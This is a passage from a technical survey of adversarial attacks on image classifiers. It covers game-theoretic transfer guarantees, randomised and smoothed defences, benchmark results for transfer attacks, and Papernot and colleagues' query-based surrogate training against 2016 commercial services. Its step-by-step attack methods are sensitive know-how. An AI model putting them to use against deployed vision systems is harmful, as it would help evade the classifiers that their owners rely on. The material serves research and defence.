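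$$\max_{g}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y\big)\big].$$

Let $v$ be the value of this game, and suppose the attacker has solved it exactly. Then every classifier in the class, including the target, has an average loss of at least $v$ on the perturbed inputs. The attacker does not need to know any of the target's weights for this guarantee.

For linear classifiers with two labels, a score of $w \cdot x$ and a max-norm budget, Bose and colleagues found the solution explicitly. The attacker's classifier has the weights

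$$w^* = \arg\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big)\big],$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If none of the weights in $w^*$ is zero, the best attack is

$$x' = x - y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*).$$

This is the ordinary max-norm attack on a linear surrogate, except that the surrogate has been trained to withstand it. The extra term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ penalises large weights, much as regularisation does. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that attacks crafted on heavily regularised surrogates transfer better.

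The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because $v$ can't be very high. Most classes include a classifier that ignores its input and gives every label the same probability. With two labels its loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so $v$ is at most 0.69. Nobody would deploy that classifier, and an attacker gains little by preparing for it. Bose and colleagues therefore add the classifier's loss on unaltered data to the game, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and report that the most effective attacks need this term. If the new game has value $v_\lambda$, the target's average loss under attack is at least

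$$v_\lambda - \lambda \times (\text{the target's loss on unaltered data}).$$

The more accurate the target is on ordinary inputs, the stronger the guarantee for the attacker.

Bose and colleagues also give conditions under which the value of the game is the same whether or not the attacker sees the classifier before choosing an attack. The loss and the distance measure must be convex, and the generator must be able to produce any perturbation within the budget. The class must also be convex, meaning that averaging the outputs of two members gives another member. Under these conditions, a defender who deploys the most robust classifier in the class gains nothing by hiding its weights. Hiding the weights of a less robust classifier may still help, since an attacker who could read them might do more damage than $v$.

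Networks with a fixed architecture do not form a convex class, though Bose and colleagues argue that they come close. There is also no proof that training the two networks against each other reaches the solution. The guarantee concerns average loss, not the target's error rate, so only experiments can show how often the attack works. On CIFAR-10, with a max-norm budget of about 8/255, attacks built with a ResNet-18 raised the average error rate of separately trained VGG-16 networks from 11.2% to 93.8%. The attacker knew the targets' training data but not their architecture. Against an adversarially trained public network, the error rate rose only from 12.9% to 21.6%. Both kinds of target had hidden weights, so the difference is probably due much more to how the networks were trained than to secrecy.

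Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, removed the need for a convex class by letting the defender draw classifiers at random. They compared the lowest error a defender can achieve against an attacker who sees the probabilities of the draw with the highest error an attacker can force without seeing them. The two are equal for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. A defender who has found the best mixture can therefore publish the models and the probabilities and keep only each draw secret, which is very close to what Kerckhoffs asked of a cipher. The result assumes an attacker who knows the true distribution of the data and has unlimited computing power, and it does not provide a method for finding the best mixture.

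### Can a random mixture beat every fixed classifier?

Whether drawing at random is worth the trouble depends on how much the defender's own models have in common. Call a classifier's expected error under the best possible attack its adversarial risk, $R$. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that

$$R(\text{mixture}) = \text{average of } R(f_i) \;-\; \text{average gap}.$$

The gap at an input is the total probability of the models that the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest total that a single perturbation can fool. In the five-model example, suppose the attacker could fool the fifth model with a different perturbation. The gap is then $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and drawing a model at random lowers the risk from 1 to 0.8. If every attack transferred to all five models, the gap would be zero and drawing at random would not lower the risk. Because the mixture includes weaker models,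 it beats the best single model only if the gap, averaged over inputs, is larger than the difference between the models' average risk and the lowest risk among them.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued for randomised defences. In their model, the attacker incurs a small penalty for each input altered, or for the distance it is moved, to represent limited resources or the risk of detection. They proved that for any fixed classifier, some mixture of two classifiers has a lower penalised risk. To build the mixture, the defender works out the best attack on the first classifier, finds the classifier that performs best against that attack, and chooses between the two at random. They also showed that in this setting an attack designed for an unknown classifier is always weaker than one designed for a known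 classifier. On CIFAR-10, their mixture had 55% accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

Meunier and colleagues dropped the penalty and gave a small example in which randomness also helps. Half of the data is at 0 on a line and has the label −1. The other half has the label +1 and is split evenly between the points −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. Classifier A answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and classifier B only to the right of 1/2. Against either classifier alone, the attacker can cause an error on every input. If the defender flips a coin between A and B, the attacker has to guess which way to move the points at 0 and is wrong half the time, so the risk falls from 1 to 3/4.

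The coin flip beats A and B, but a fixed classifier that always answers −1 does better still. It is wrong on half the data whatever the attacker does, so its risk is 1/2. No classifier, random or fixed, can do better, because the attacker could move all the points to 0, where the labels are evenly split.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that with two labels and no penalty there is always a fixed classifier that does at least as well as the random one. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier answers +1 at $x$. For any threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, define a fixed classifier $h^\alpha$ that answers +1 exactly when $h(x) > \alpha$. Then

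$$R(h) \;\ge\; \int_0^1 R(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha \;\ge\; \inf_\alpha R(h^\alpha).$$

The random classifier's risk is at least the average risk over all thresholds, and some threshold has a risk no higher than that average. In the example, any threshold below 1/2 gives a classifier with risk 1, and any threshold of 1/2 or more gives the classifier that always answers −1, which has risk 1/2. The average is 3/4, which is also the coin flip's risk.

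For a set of models drawn at random, the threshold classifier is a weighted vote. With two labels, the table compares a random draw from five equally likely models with a simple majority vote among them.

| Most models that one perturbation can fool | Random draw, one attempt | New draw each time, three attempts | Majority vote, any number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 48.8% | 0% |
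| 2 of 5 | 40% | 78.4% | 0% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 93.6% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 99.2% | 100% |

The vote does better than the random draw as long as no perturbation fools a majority of the models, and repeated attempts do not help the attacker. But the vote requires running all five models for each answer, whereas the random draw runs one. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) constructed a case in which averaging the models' outputs, another fixed combination, has a higher risk than any of the models. They also proved that a random draw never has a higher risk than the worst model in the set. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), the defender removes the randomness by drawing several sets of random values in advance and always taking a majority vote over them. With enough draws, the fixed vote's loss under attack stays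 close to that of the random classifier.

The theorems are consistent because they concern different games. Pinot and colleagues penalise the attacker. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues do not, and they let the defender use a vote that may lie outside the original set of models. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, note that much of the theory covers only two labels and conclude that randomness can be important when there are more. In some examples with three or more labels, the best classifier has to be random.

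The practical evidence for mixtures is less encouraging. Meunier and colleagues beat ordinary adversarial training by little more than one percentage point, and training two models took about four times as long. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, later work found that random mixtures were more vulnerable than their designers had claimed. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues say the same of both Pinot's and Meunier's training methods, so the 55% on CIFAR-10 is probably too optimistic. A mixture can look strong because the attack used to test it handled the randomness badly. Attackers have also broken defences that transform the input at random by including the same transformations in the attack.

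### Randomised smoothing

Randomness can also give a guarantee that does not depend on hiding the model. In randomised smoothing, a defender starts with any classifier $f$, called the base classifier, and adds random noise to many copies of the input. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

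The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian and independent for each input value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

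$$R_{\text{cert}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose that $\sigma = 0.5$ and that $f$ answers "cat" on at least 90% of the noisy copies, so no other label gets more than 10%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$, the certified radius is

$$R_{\text{cert}} = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64 .$$

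The proof for two labels works by finding the worst possible base classifier. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all base classifiers that answer "cat" with probability $p_A$ at the original point, the one that loses the most is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. Its probability of answering "cat" falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big),$$

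which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With the numbers above, this limit is again 0.64. The argument assumes nothing about $f$, so the attacker may know its architecture, weights and hyperparameters, as well as $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone.

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy, because the base classifier has to recognise very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

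| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, falling to 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

These radii are small compared with the perturbations used in transfer attacks. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an attacker shifts each one by 16/255, the usual max-norm budget, the perturbation has a Euclidean norm of about 24. A certified radius of 0.64 covers a max-norm budget of only about 0.4/255, less than half of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified. It does not cover rotating the image or placing a large sticker on the object unless the change falls within the radius.

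Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network, so the defender estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies. The certificate then holds with high probability instead of certainty, and an input with a close vote can get different answers on different attempts. When Lucas and colleagues sent each CIFAR-10 test image repeatedly, smoothing with fresh noise became less accurate than smoothing with fixed noise as they counted more attempts, even with 100 noisy copies per answer. But if the noise is fixed, an attacker who knew its exact values could look for an input on which they give a misleading vote, and the formula does not rule this out.

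### How far weights resemble a key

*SoK* (2024), a framework for describing what attackers know, relates attacks on classifiers to the security games of cryptography. In these games, a cipher is secure if an attacker without the key does barely better than guessing. One guess at a 128-bit key is right with probability $2^{-128}$, and a wrong key yields nothing useful. By the same measure, an attacker facing the draw among five models has an 80% chance of success per attempt, so the draw provides about a third of a bit of security.

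An attacker facing a hidden model uses a surrogate model as a guess at the key. Suppose the target is wrong on a share $a$ of ordinary inputs and the surrogate on a share $b$. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they agree on at least $1 - a - b$ of the inputs. Two models with 95% accuracy therefore agree at least 90% of the time, however differently their developers trained them. By comparison, two unrelated sets of answers would agree about 10% of the time if there were ten equally common labels. The defender cannot reduce the overlap much without making the model less accurate.

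Models that agree on ordinary inputs can still disagree on adversarial ones, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with marked digits. The choice of model could therefore, in principle, work like a secret key. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an extreme case with a single input and a linear classifier for every direction, each with its boundary at a distance of exactly $\epsilon$ from the input. The attacker can fool any one of these classifiers by stepping straight towards its boundary, but that step fools none of the others. If the defender draws the direction at random, the attack succeeds with probability zero.

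This protection depends strongly on the attacker's budget. In two dimensions, an attacker who can move twice as far fools every classifier whose direction lies within 60 degrees of the step, which is a third of them. Three attempts against new draws then have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. In higher dimensions the share is smaller. The example also has only one input, so a classifier that outputs that input's correct label for everything would be just as safe. On a real task, models have to use whatever predicts the label, and in experiments on digits, Szegedy et al. and Tramèr et al. both found that separately trained models shared many adversarial examples.

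## Experiments on attacks that never query the target

An attacker who never queries the target has to develop the perturbation entirely on a surrogate model and submit it without first testing it on the target. Most experiments on such attacks use ImageNet photographs, and most of the methods they compare are modifications of the iterated gradient attack meant to improve its transfer, which is poor in the unmodified version.

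### Why the plain iterated attack overfits

Wang and colleagues perturbed 1,000 images using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and submitted them to other ImageNet classifiers. The targets included convolutional networks such as VGG-16 and four vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. The plain ten-step attack fooled the surrogate almost every time, but it fooled the transformers on only 12.3% of the images on average. Using the whole perturbation budget in one step raised that average to 16.0%.

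The cause resembles overfitting in ordinary training, except that the attacker fits pixels to a fixed set of weights. The first step follows the slope of the surrogate's loss at the original image, where the loss of other models often slopes in a similar direction. Later steps may instead follow directions that raise only the surrogate's loss, because the procedure does not distinguish these from directions that many models share.

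Developers reduce overfitting by smoothing the updates, training on altered copies of the data and averaging several networks. Attackers have borrowed all of these.

### Momentum and flat maxima

The simplest repair is to keep a running total of past gradients and step in the direction of the total. With $\hat\theta$ for the surrogate's weights and $g^0 = 0$, the momentum attack computes

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\,g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(\hat\theta, x^{t}, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\hat\theta, x^{t}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(g^{t+1}\big)\Big).$$

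The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier steps keep. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts all steps on the same scale, so one steep spot cannot outweigh the rest. Suppose $\mu = 1$ and the scaled gradients for one pixel over four steps are 3, −2, 3 and −2. The plain attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down, back to where it started. The running totals are 3, 1, 4 and 2, so the momentum attack moves it up every time. Momentum requires no extra gradient computations, and it raised the success rate against VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%.

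Other methods also average over nearby points. Variance tuning in effect replaces the gradient at the current point with the mean gradient around it. A further group looks for a flat maximum, where the surrogate's loss stays high even if the input changes a little more:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\epsilon_n}\; L(\hat\theta,\,x'+n,\,y).$$

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that the evidence linking flatness to transfer is conflicting, though the link has an attractive explanation. If the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, a point on a broad plateau of high loss will probably still have high loss on the target, while a point on a narrow peak may not.

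### Transformed inputs and several surrogates

The attacker can also compute the gradient on altered copies of the image and average the results:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(\hat\theta,\,T_i(x),\,y\big).$$

Each $T_i$ is a random transformation, such as resizing the image slightly and padding it to its original size. A program that applies $T_i$ and then runs the surrogate is a slightly different classifier for the same task, so the attacker gets many surrogates from one network. A perturbation that works only when every pixel lines up exactly helps against few of these surrogates, and its contribution mostly cancels in the average. Later methods shuffle and rotate blocks of the image, warp it or mix in other images.

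Using several different networks takes the same idea further. Let $p_k(y \mid x)$ be the probability that surrogate $k$ gives to the correct label. The original ensemble attack averages these probabilities and solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_k(y \mid x+\delta), \qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k} w_k = 1 .$$

Other versions average the networks' raw scores or their losses. The choice changes how the attack behaves once it has fooled some of the surrogates. When probabilities are averaged, a surrogate that gives the correct label almost no probability contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so later steps concentrate on the other surrogates. That surrogate still influences the direction of later steps if losses are averaged instead.

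### Intermediate features and altered surrogates

Feature-based attacks aim at a middle layer of the surrogate, because different networks are more likely to share its description of the image than the final scores. One widely copied method, FIA, hides random parts of the image several times and computes the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's features $\phi$ each time. It uses the average gradient as a set of weights $\omega$ and then minimises

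$$\sum_j \omega_j\,\phi_j(x+\delta).$$

FIA suppresses the features that consistently support the correct label across the masked copies, and gives little weight to features that matter in only one copy. Gupta and colleagues found that perturbations added inside a network do not transfer, but FIA changes pixels and uses the internal features only to guide those changes. Attacks on commercial systems that read images rely on related methods.

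The attacker can also alter the surrogate. Many networks, including ResNet-50, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The skip gradient method (SGM) gives these connections more weight when computing gradients. DRA and LGV train the surrogate further. DRA fine-tunes it so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class, and LGV uses a high learning rate to collect a series of variants.

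### The methods under one protocol

Wang and colleagues ran all of these attacks on the same images with the usual budget of 16/255. The ensemble attacks in the table used four convolutional networks as surrogates, and the others used ResNet-50. The third column averages the success rates against the four transformers, which none of these attacks used as surrogates.

| Attack | Main change | Four transformers | Adversarially trained network |
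|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ten-step attack | None | 12.3% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 22.8% | 40.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | Momentum and variance tuning | 46.7% | 41.9% |
| MEF | Search for a flat maximum | 81.6% | 47.6% |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| OPS | Many transformations with random perturbations | 94.8% | 60.9% |
| FIA | Weighted intermediate features | 24.7% | 41.1% |
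| BFA | Refined version of FIA's objective | 73.5% | 44.6% |
| SGM | More gradient through skip connections | 33.9% | 41.3% |
| DRA | Fine-tuned surrogate | 82.0% | 70.8% |
| Plain ensemble | Four surrogates | 54.4% | 43.4% |
| MBA | Many sampled variants of the surrogates | 71.0% | 48.6% |

Hiding an ordinary network's weights therefore does little to protect it from the best of these methods. OPS fooled the transformers on about 95% of the images, even though its surrogate was a convolutional network.

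The last column is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues' success rate includes the target's ordinary mistakes. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks often misclassify a third or more of unaltered images, so rates close to 40% may include few real successes. The plain attack already scores 39.7%, and five of the eleven improved attacks add only about one or two points. Only the attacks that score well above 40%, such as OPS and DRA, are clear evidence of transfer.

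Newer attacks are not always better. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, two later gradient methods, perform worse than variance tuning, and several methods that use many transformed images do not beat DEM, an early extension of DIM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons in earlier papers. Some papers left out strong attacks of the same kind, and some compared new transformation attacks with gradient attacks, which tend to be weaker. In 2023, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, a comparison of more than 30 methods, had already warned about unfair comparisons and about tests with too few surrogates and targets.

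However, the review's summary of ensemble attacks does not match its results. It concludes that methods which adjust the surrogates' weights or gradients outperform plain averaging, and cites four of them. Averaged over all 13 tested models, the plain ensemble scored 66.8%. Only one of the four methods beat it, with 67.1%, and the others scored 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. The common weakness attack from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) scored lowest. It looks for a flat region close to every surrogate's own maximum, and it had improved transfer in that paper's experiments. Its settings may have suited those experiments better than the review's.

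These averages also overstate transfer because they include the surrogates. Four of the 13 models in the ensemble tests were used to build the attack, and the plain ensemble fooled each of them on more than 99% of the images.

Differences in computation also complicate the comparison. Many of the strongest methods compute gradients on several copies of the image at every step, and Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report how much computation their methods use. They also caution against ranking the families, because an attacker can combine them. They did not test such combinations, which might transfer better than any method in the table.

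### The choice of surrogates

Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *TransferBench*, varied the surrogates as well as the attack, in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They focused on ensemble attacks that allow a few queries. Such an attack computes a perturbation using weighted surrogates, submits the result to the target, uses the answer to adjust the weights or another setting, and tries again. The benchmark also includes methods that skip this refinement, so readers can see what the queries add. The eight published attacks that Brau and colleagues list use between 3 and 20 surrogates, and a pool of 20 is more likely than a pool of 3 to include a model close to the target.

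The surrogates belong to the target's family of architectures in the "homogeneous" scenario and to other families in the "heterogeneous" scenario. A third scenario uses robust targets. Attacks transferred well from surrogates in the target's family but much worse from surrogates in other families. Brau and colleagues conclude that the surrogates' similarity to the target explains most of the gains that earlier researchers had credited to the design of their attacks. The published methods did worse than simple baselines in every scenario, and robust targets remained hard to fool.

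This is some evidence for keeping the architecture secret, since an attacker who knows it can choose surrogates from the right family. But the size of the advantage depends on the attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, moving from ResNet-50 to transformers severely weakened the momentum attack but hardly affected OPS.

Using queries to adjust the surrogates' weights never improved on weighting every surrogate equally, probably because one or two answers from the target reveal too little about its loss to guide the next perturbation. Attackers did better if they kept the weights equal and used each query only to check whether the latest attempt had worked. The gain then comes from having several attempts.

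### Robust targets

Djilani and colleagues tested nine attacks that make no queries and four that do, on 5,000 ImageNet images. They set the perturbation budget at 4/255, a quarter of what Wang and colleagues used. They count an attack as successful if it changes the target's answer, so the target's ordinary mistakes don't inflate the success rate. *BlackboxBench* (2023), another large comparison of black-box attacks, uses the same definition.

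The first experiment used two ResNet-50 targets, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. LGV, built on an ordinary surrogate, fooled the ordinary target on 90.1% of the images and the adversarially trained one on 2.9%. The momentum attack fooled the adversarially trained target on only 1.7%. The small perturbation budget explains part of the low success against that target, but even at 16/255 none of the query-free attacks exceeded 20%.

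AutoAttack, a standard test that uses the target's own gradients, fooled the same adversarially trained network on 43.8% of the images. An attacker without the weights lost most of that success, but LGV still succeeded nine times out of ten against the ordinary network. Hiding the weights therefore protected the robust network much more than the ordinary one.

Defences that rank high in white-box tests do not always resist transfer attacks well. One defence, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, placed second on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. But several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary half shared weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates. Making a robust network larger helped against AutoAttack but had little effect on most transfer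 attacks.

### Robust surrogates

The surrogates in those tests were unlike the robust targets, so Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with adversarially trained surrogates. Against Swin-L, the most robust target, the success rate of GHOST, which creates random variants of a surrogate by disturbing its internal connections, rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. AutoAttack, with full access to Swin-L, reached 26.0%. Across all the attacks and robust targets, including attacks that made queries, changing the surrogate raised the success rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

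Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same change lowered attack success by an average of 35.2 points. GHOST fell from 49.4% to 18.0%, but LGV fell only from 87.4% to 81.3%. Djilani and colleagues also measured the cosine between the models' input gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were more closely aligned with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures differed greatly. This agrees with the first-order theory of Demontis and colleagues, in which the cosine determines how much of the white-box damage transfers.

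*Defense That Attacks* found robust (adversarially trained) surrogates useful against both ordinary and robust targets. It used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. It tested 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the input. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

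| Images submitted | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Built on ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Built on adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Switching to adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy by another 35 points on robust targets but by only 6 on ordinary ones. Both studies therefore support using a robust surrogate against a robust target, but they disagree about ordinary targets. Even in *Defense That Attacks*, an ordinary surrogate from the target's own family could work better. Attacks built on an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of the larger, ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5%, while attacks built on the adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%.

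The degree of robustness may explain the disagreement. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* had trained against perturbations of only 2/255, an eighth of the budget used in the transfer attacks. A direct attack at 5/255 reduced the adversarially trained DenseNet121 to 8% accuracy. Djilani and colleagues describe their models as extremely robust and those in other studies as mildly robust. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) also found that a "slightly robust" surrogate substantially improves targeted transfer, even between convolutional networks and transformers. A little adversarial training may remove features peculiar to the surrogate, while a lot of it may also remove fragile features that ordinary targets still use. The larger attack budget in *Defense That Attacks* could also have helped transfer by allowing the attack to change more robust features. Varying the training and attack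 budgets separately would help to settle this.

A developer who publishes a robust model also gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other robust models. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust has to guess which kind of surrogate to use, or craft the attack on both kinds.

### Why targeted attacks transfer less often

Let $z_1, \dots, z_C$ be the target's scores for its $C$ labels. An untargeted attack needs

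$$z_k > z_y \quad \text{for at least one } k \neq y,$$

while an attack aimed at label $t$ needs

$$z_t > z_k \quad \text{for every } k \neq t .$$

A perturbation that succeeds as a targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one, so for the same set of perturbations the untargeted success rate can never be lower than the targeted rate. With 1,000 ImageNet labels, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any of the 999 wrong ones, while a targeted attack needs one specific label. That label may have nothing to do with the picture, in which case the perturbation has to change the model's output more within the same size limit.

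Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of ten. The plain ensemble reached the chosen label on about 99% of the images for three of its four surrogates, but on an average of only 0.6% for the transformers, compared with 54.4% for its untargeted attack. The targeted attack had overfitted to the surrogates and exploited almost nothing that the transformers shared with them.

Better methods close much of this gap. L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations during the attack, fooled the transformers on 79.6% of the images in the untargeted tests and produced the chosen label on 73.7% in the targeted tests. L2T also matched or beat the Everywhere Attack on every model tested. The Everywhere Attack averaged 49.1% against the transformers, although Wang and colleagues call it the best targeted attack based on transformations.

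Against adversarially trained targets, however, every targeted attack except OPS produced the chosen label on at most 0.3% of the images. This supports the suspicion that many of the 40% untargeted "successes" were ordinary errors. OPS reached 45.2%, which is surprising because it reached only 19.7% against the undefended VGG-16. Another group should reproduce this result before anyone relies on it.

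### What laboratory success rates leave out

A benchmark can report the best of a hundred attacks because its designers can see how each one did on the target. An attacker who never queries the target has to choose both the attack and the surrogate in advance. If a study tries several surrogates and reports the most successful, its success rate depends on knowledge that a real attacker would lack. A fairer test would use one group of models to choose the attack and surrogate, and another to measure the success rate.

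The surrogates and targets in these comparisons are also trained on much the same data. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark they all use the same ImageNet labels, whereas the owner of a private model may have collected different images and defined different categories. In Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiment, enlarged perturbations transferred less than half as often when the two networks had no training images in common. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) sets out test scenarios in which the attacker and the target's owner can differ in their data sources, architectures and class balance.

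Practical details can lower the rates further. Several studies test adversarial examples as arrays of decimal numbers, but an attacker usually has to upload an image file, whose pixel values are whole numbers. Saving the image rounds away part of the perturbation, and JPEG compression can remove more. Wang and colleagues recommend saving every example as an ordinary image file before testing it. They also recommend using the newer weights for the ResNet models in torchvision, a software library, because those models were trained with more varied images and are harder to fool. Success rates measured on the old weights may therefore overstate how often an attack would fool a model that a company downloads today.

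## Experiments on surrogates built from queries

An attacker who has little labelled data but can query the target can send it inputs and train a surrogate on its answers. Researchers call this model extraction. For a transfer attack, the surrogate only has to make similar mistakes to the target's on adversarial inputs, whereas someone who copies a model to avoid paying for it needs the copy to work as well as the original.

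### Growing a training set from a hundred images

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who knows the task, has about 100 suitable images and sees only the label the target assigns to each input. This attacker can't try every possible input, since there are $2^{784}$ possible digit images with 784 pixels even if each pixel is purely black or white. Surrogates trained on the target's labels for points chosen with random noise did not learn the task, probably because those points were unlike real inputs.

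The method that worked makes new images out of old ones:

1. Collect a small seed set $S_0$, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
5. Add a shifted copy of every image to the set, and go back to step 3.

The shift in step 5 depends on the current surrogate. Write $f(x)$ for the target's label and $\hat p_k(x)$ for the probability that the surrogate gives to label $k$. After round $r$ the training set becomes

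$$S_{r+1} = S_r \,\cup\, \Big\{\, x + \lambda\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \hat p_{f(x)}(x)\big) \;:\; x\in S_r \Big\}.$$

If the target labels an image a 7, the attacker computes whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the surrogate's probability of a 7, then shifts each pixel by $\lambda = 0.1$ in the direction that raises it. The surrogate's output changes quickly in this direction, so the target's label for the shifted image is a useful check on the surrogate. The procedure is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the surrogate's class probabilities with respect to the pixels.

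A positive step makes the surrogate more confident of the label, which often takes the image away from the surrogate's decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues later let the step change sign every $\tau$ rounds:

$$\lambda_r = \lambda\,(-1)^{\lfloor r/\tau\rfloor}.$$

After nine rounds against a neural network, alternating the direction of the steps raised the share of test digits on which surrogate and target agreed from 78.0% to 89.3%. One suggested explanation is that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the valid range, where clipping distorts them. The negative steps also lower the surrogate's confidence and so explore inputs nearer its decision boundary, which may be part of the benefit.

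### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

In 2016 MetaMind, Amazon and Google offered services that trained a classifier automatically on a customer's data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training images to each service and then attacked the resulting models. They could not see the weights and had little or no control over how the services trained the models. They knew the training data but did not use it to build the surrogates.

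MetaMind's model had 94.97% accuracy. One surrogate started from 150 MNIST test images, and another from 100 digits that the researchers drew with a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the surrogates had accuracies of only 81.2% and 67.0%. The researchers then used each surrogate to alter the 10,000 MNIST test images with the fast gradient sign method, under a max-norm limit of 0.3. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images altered using the first surrogate and 78.72% of those altered using the second. So the attack worked almost as well when the surrogate started from hand-drawn digits instead of MNIST images.

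The models at Amazon and Google each had about 92% accuracy. To attack them, the researchers used 100 MNIST seeds and two kinds of surrogate, a neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. The table shows the share of 10,000 altered test images that each target misclassified, again with a budget of 0.3. These rates include the roughly 8% of images that the targets misclassified even without alteration.

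| Queries used to train the surrogate | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The first two rows follow from the training set doubling each round. Only the new images need labels, so $n$ seeds and $r$ rounds require $n\cdot 2^r$ queries. With 100 seeds, three rounds take 800 queries, six take 6,400, and ten would take 102,400. By the same formula, the 150-seed attack on MetaMind took 9,600.

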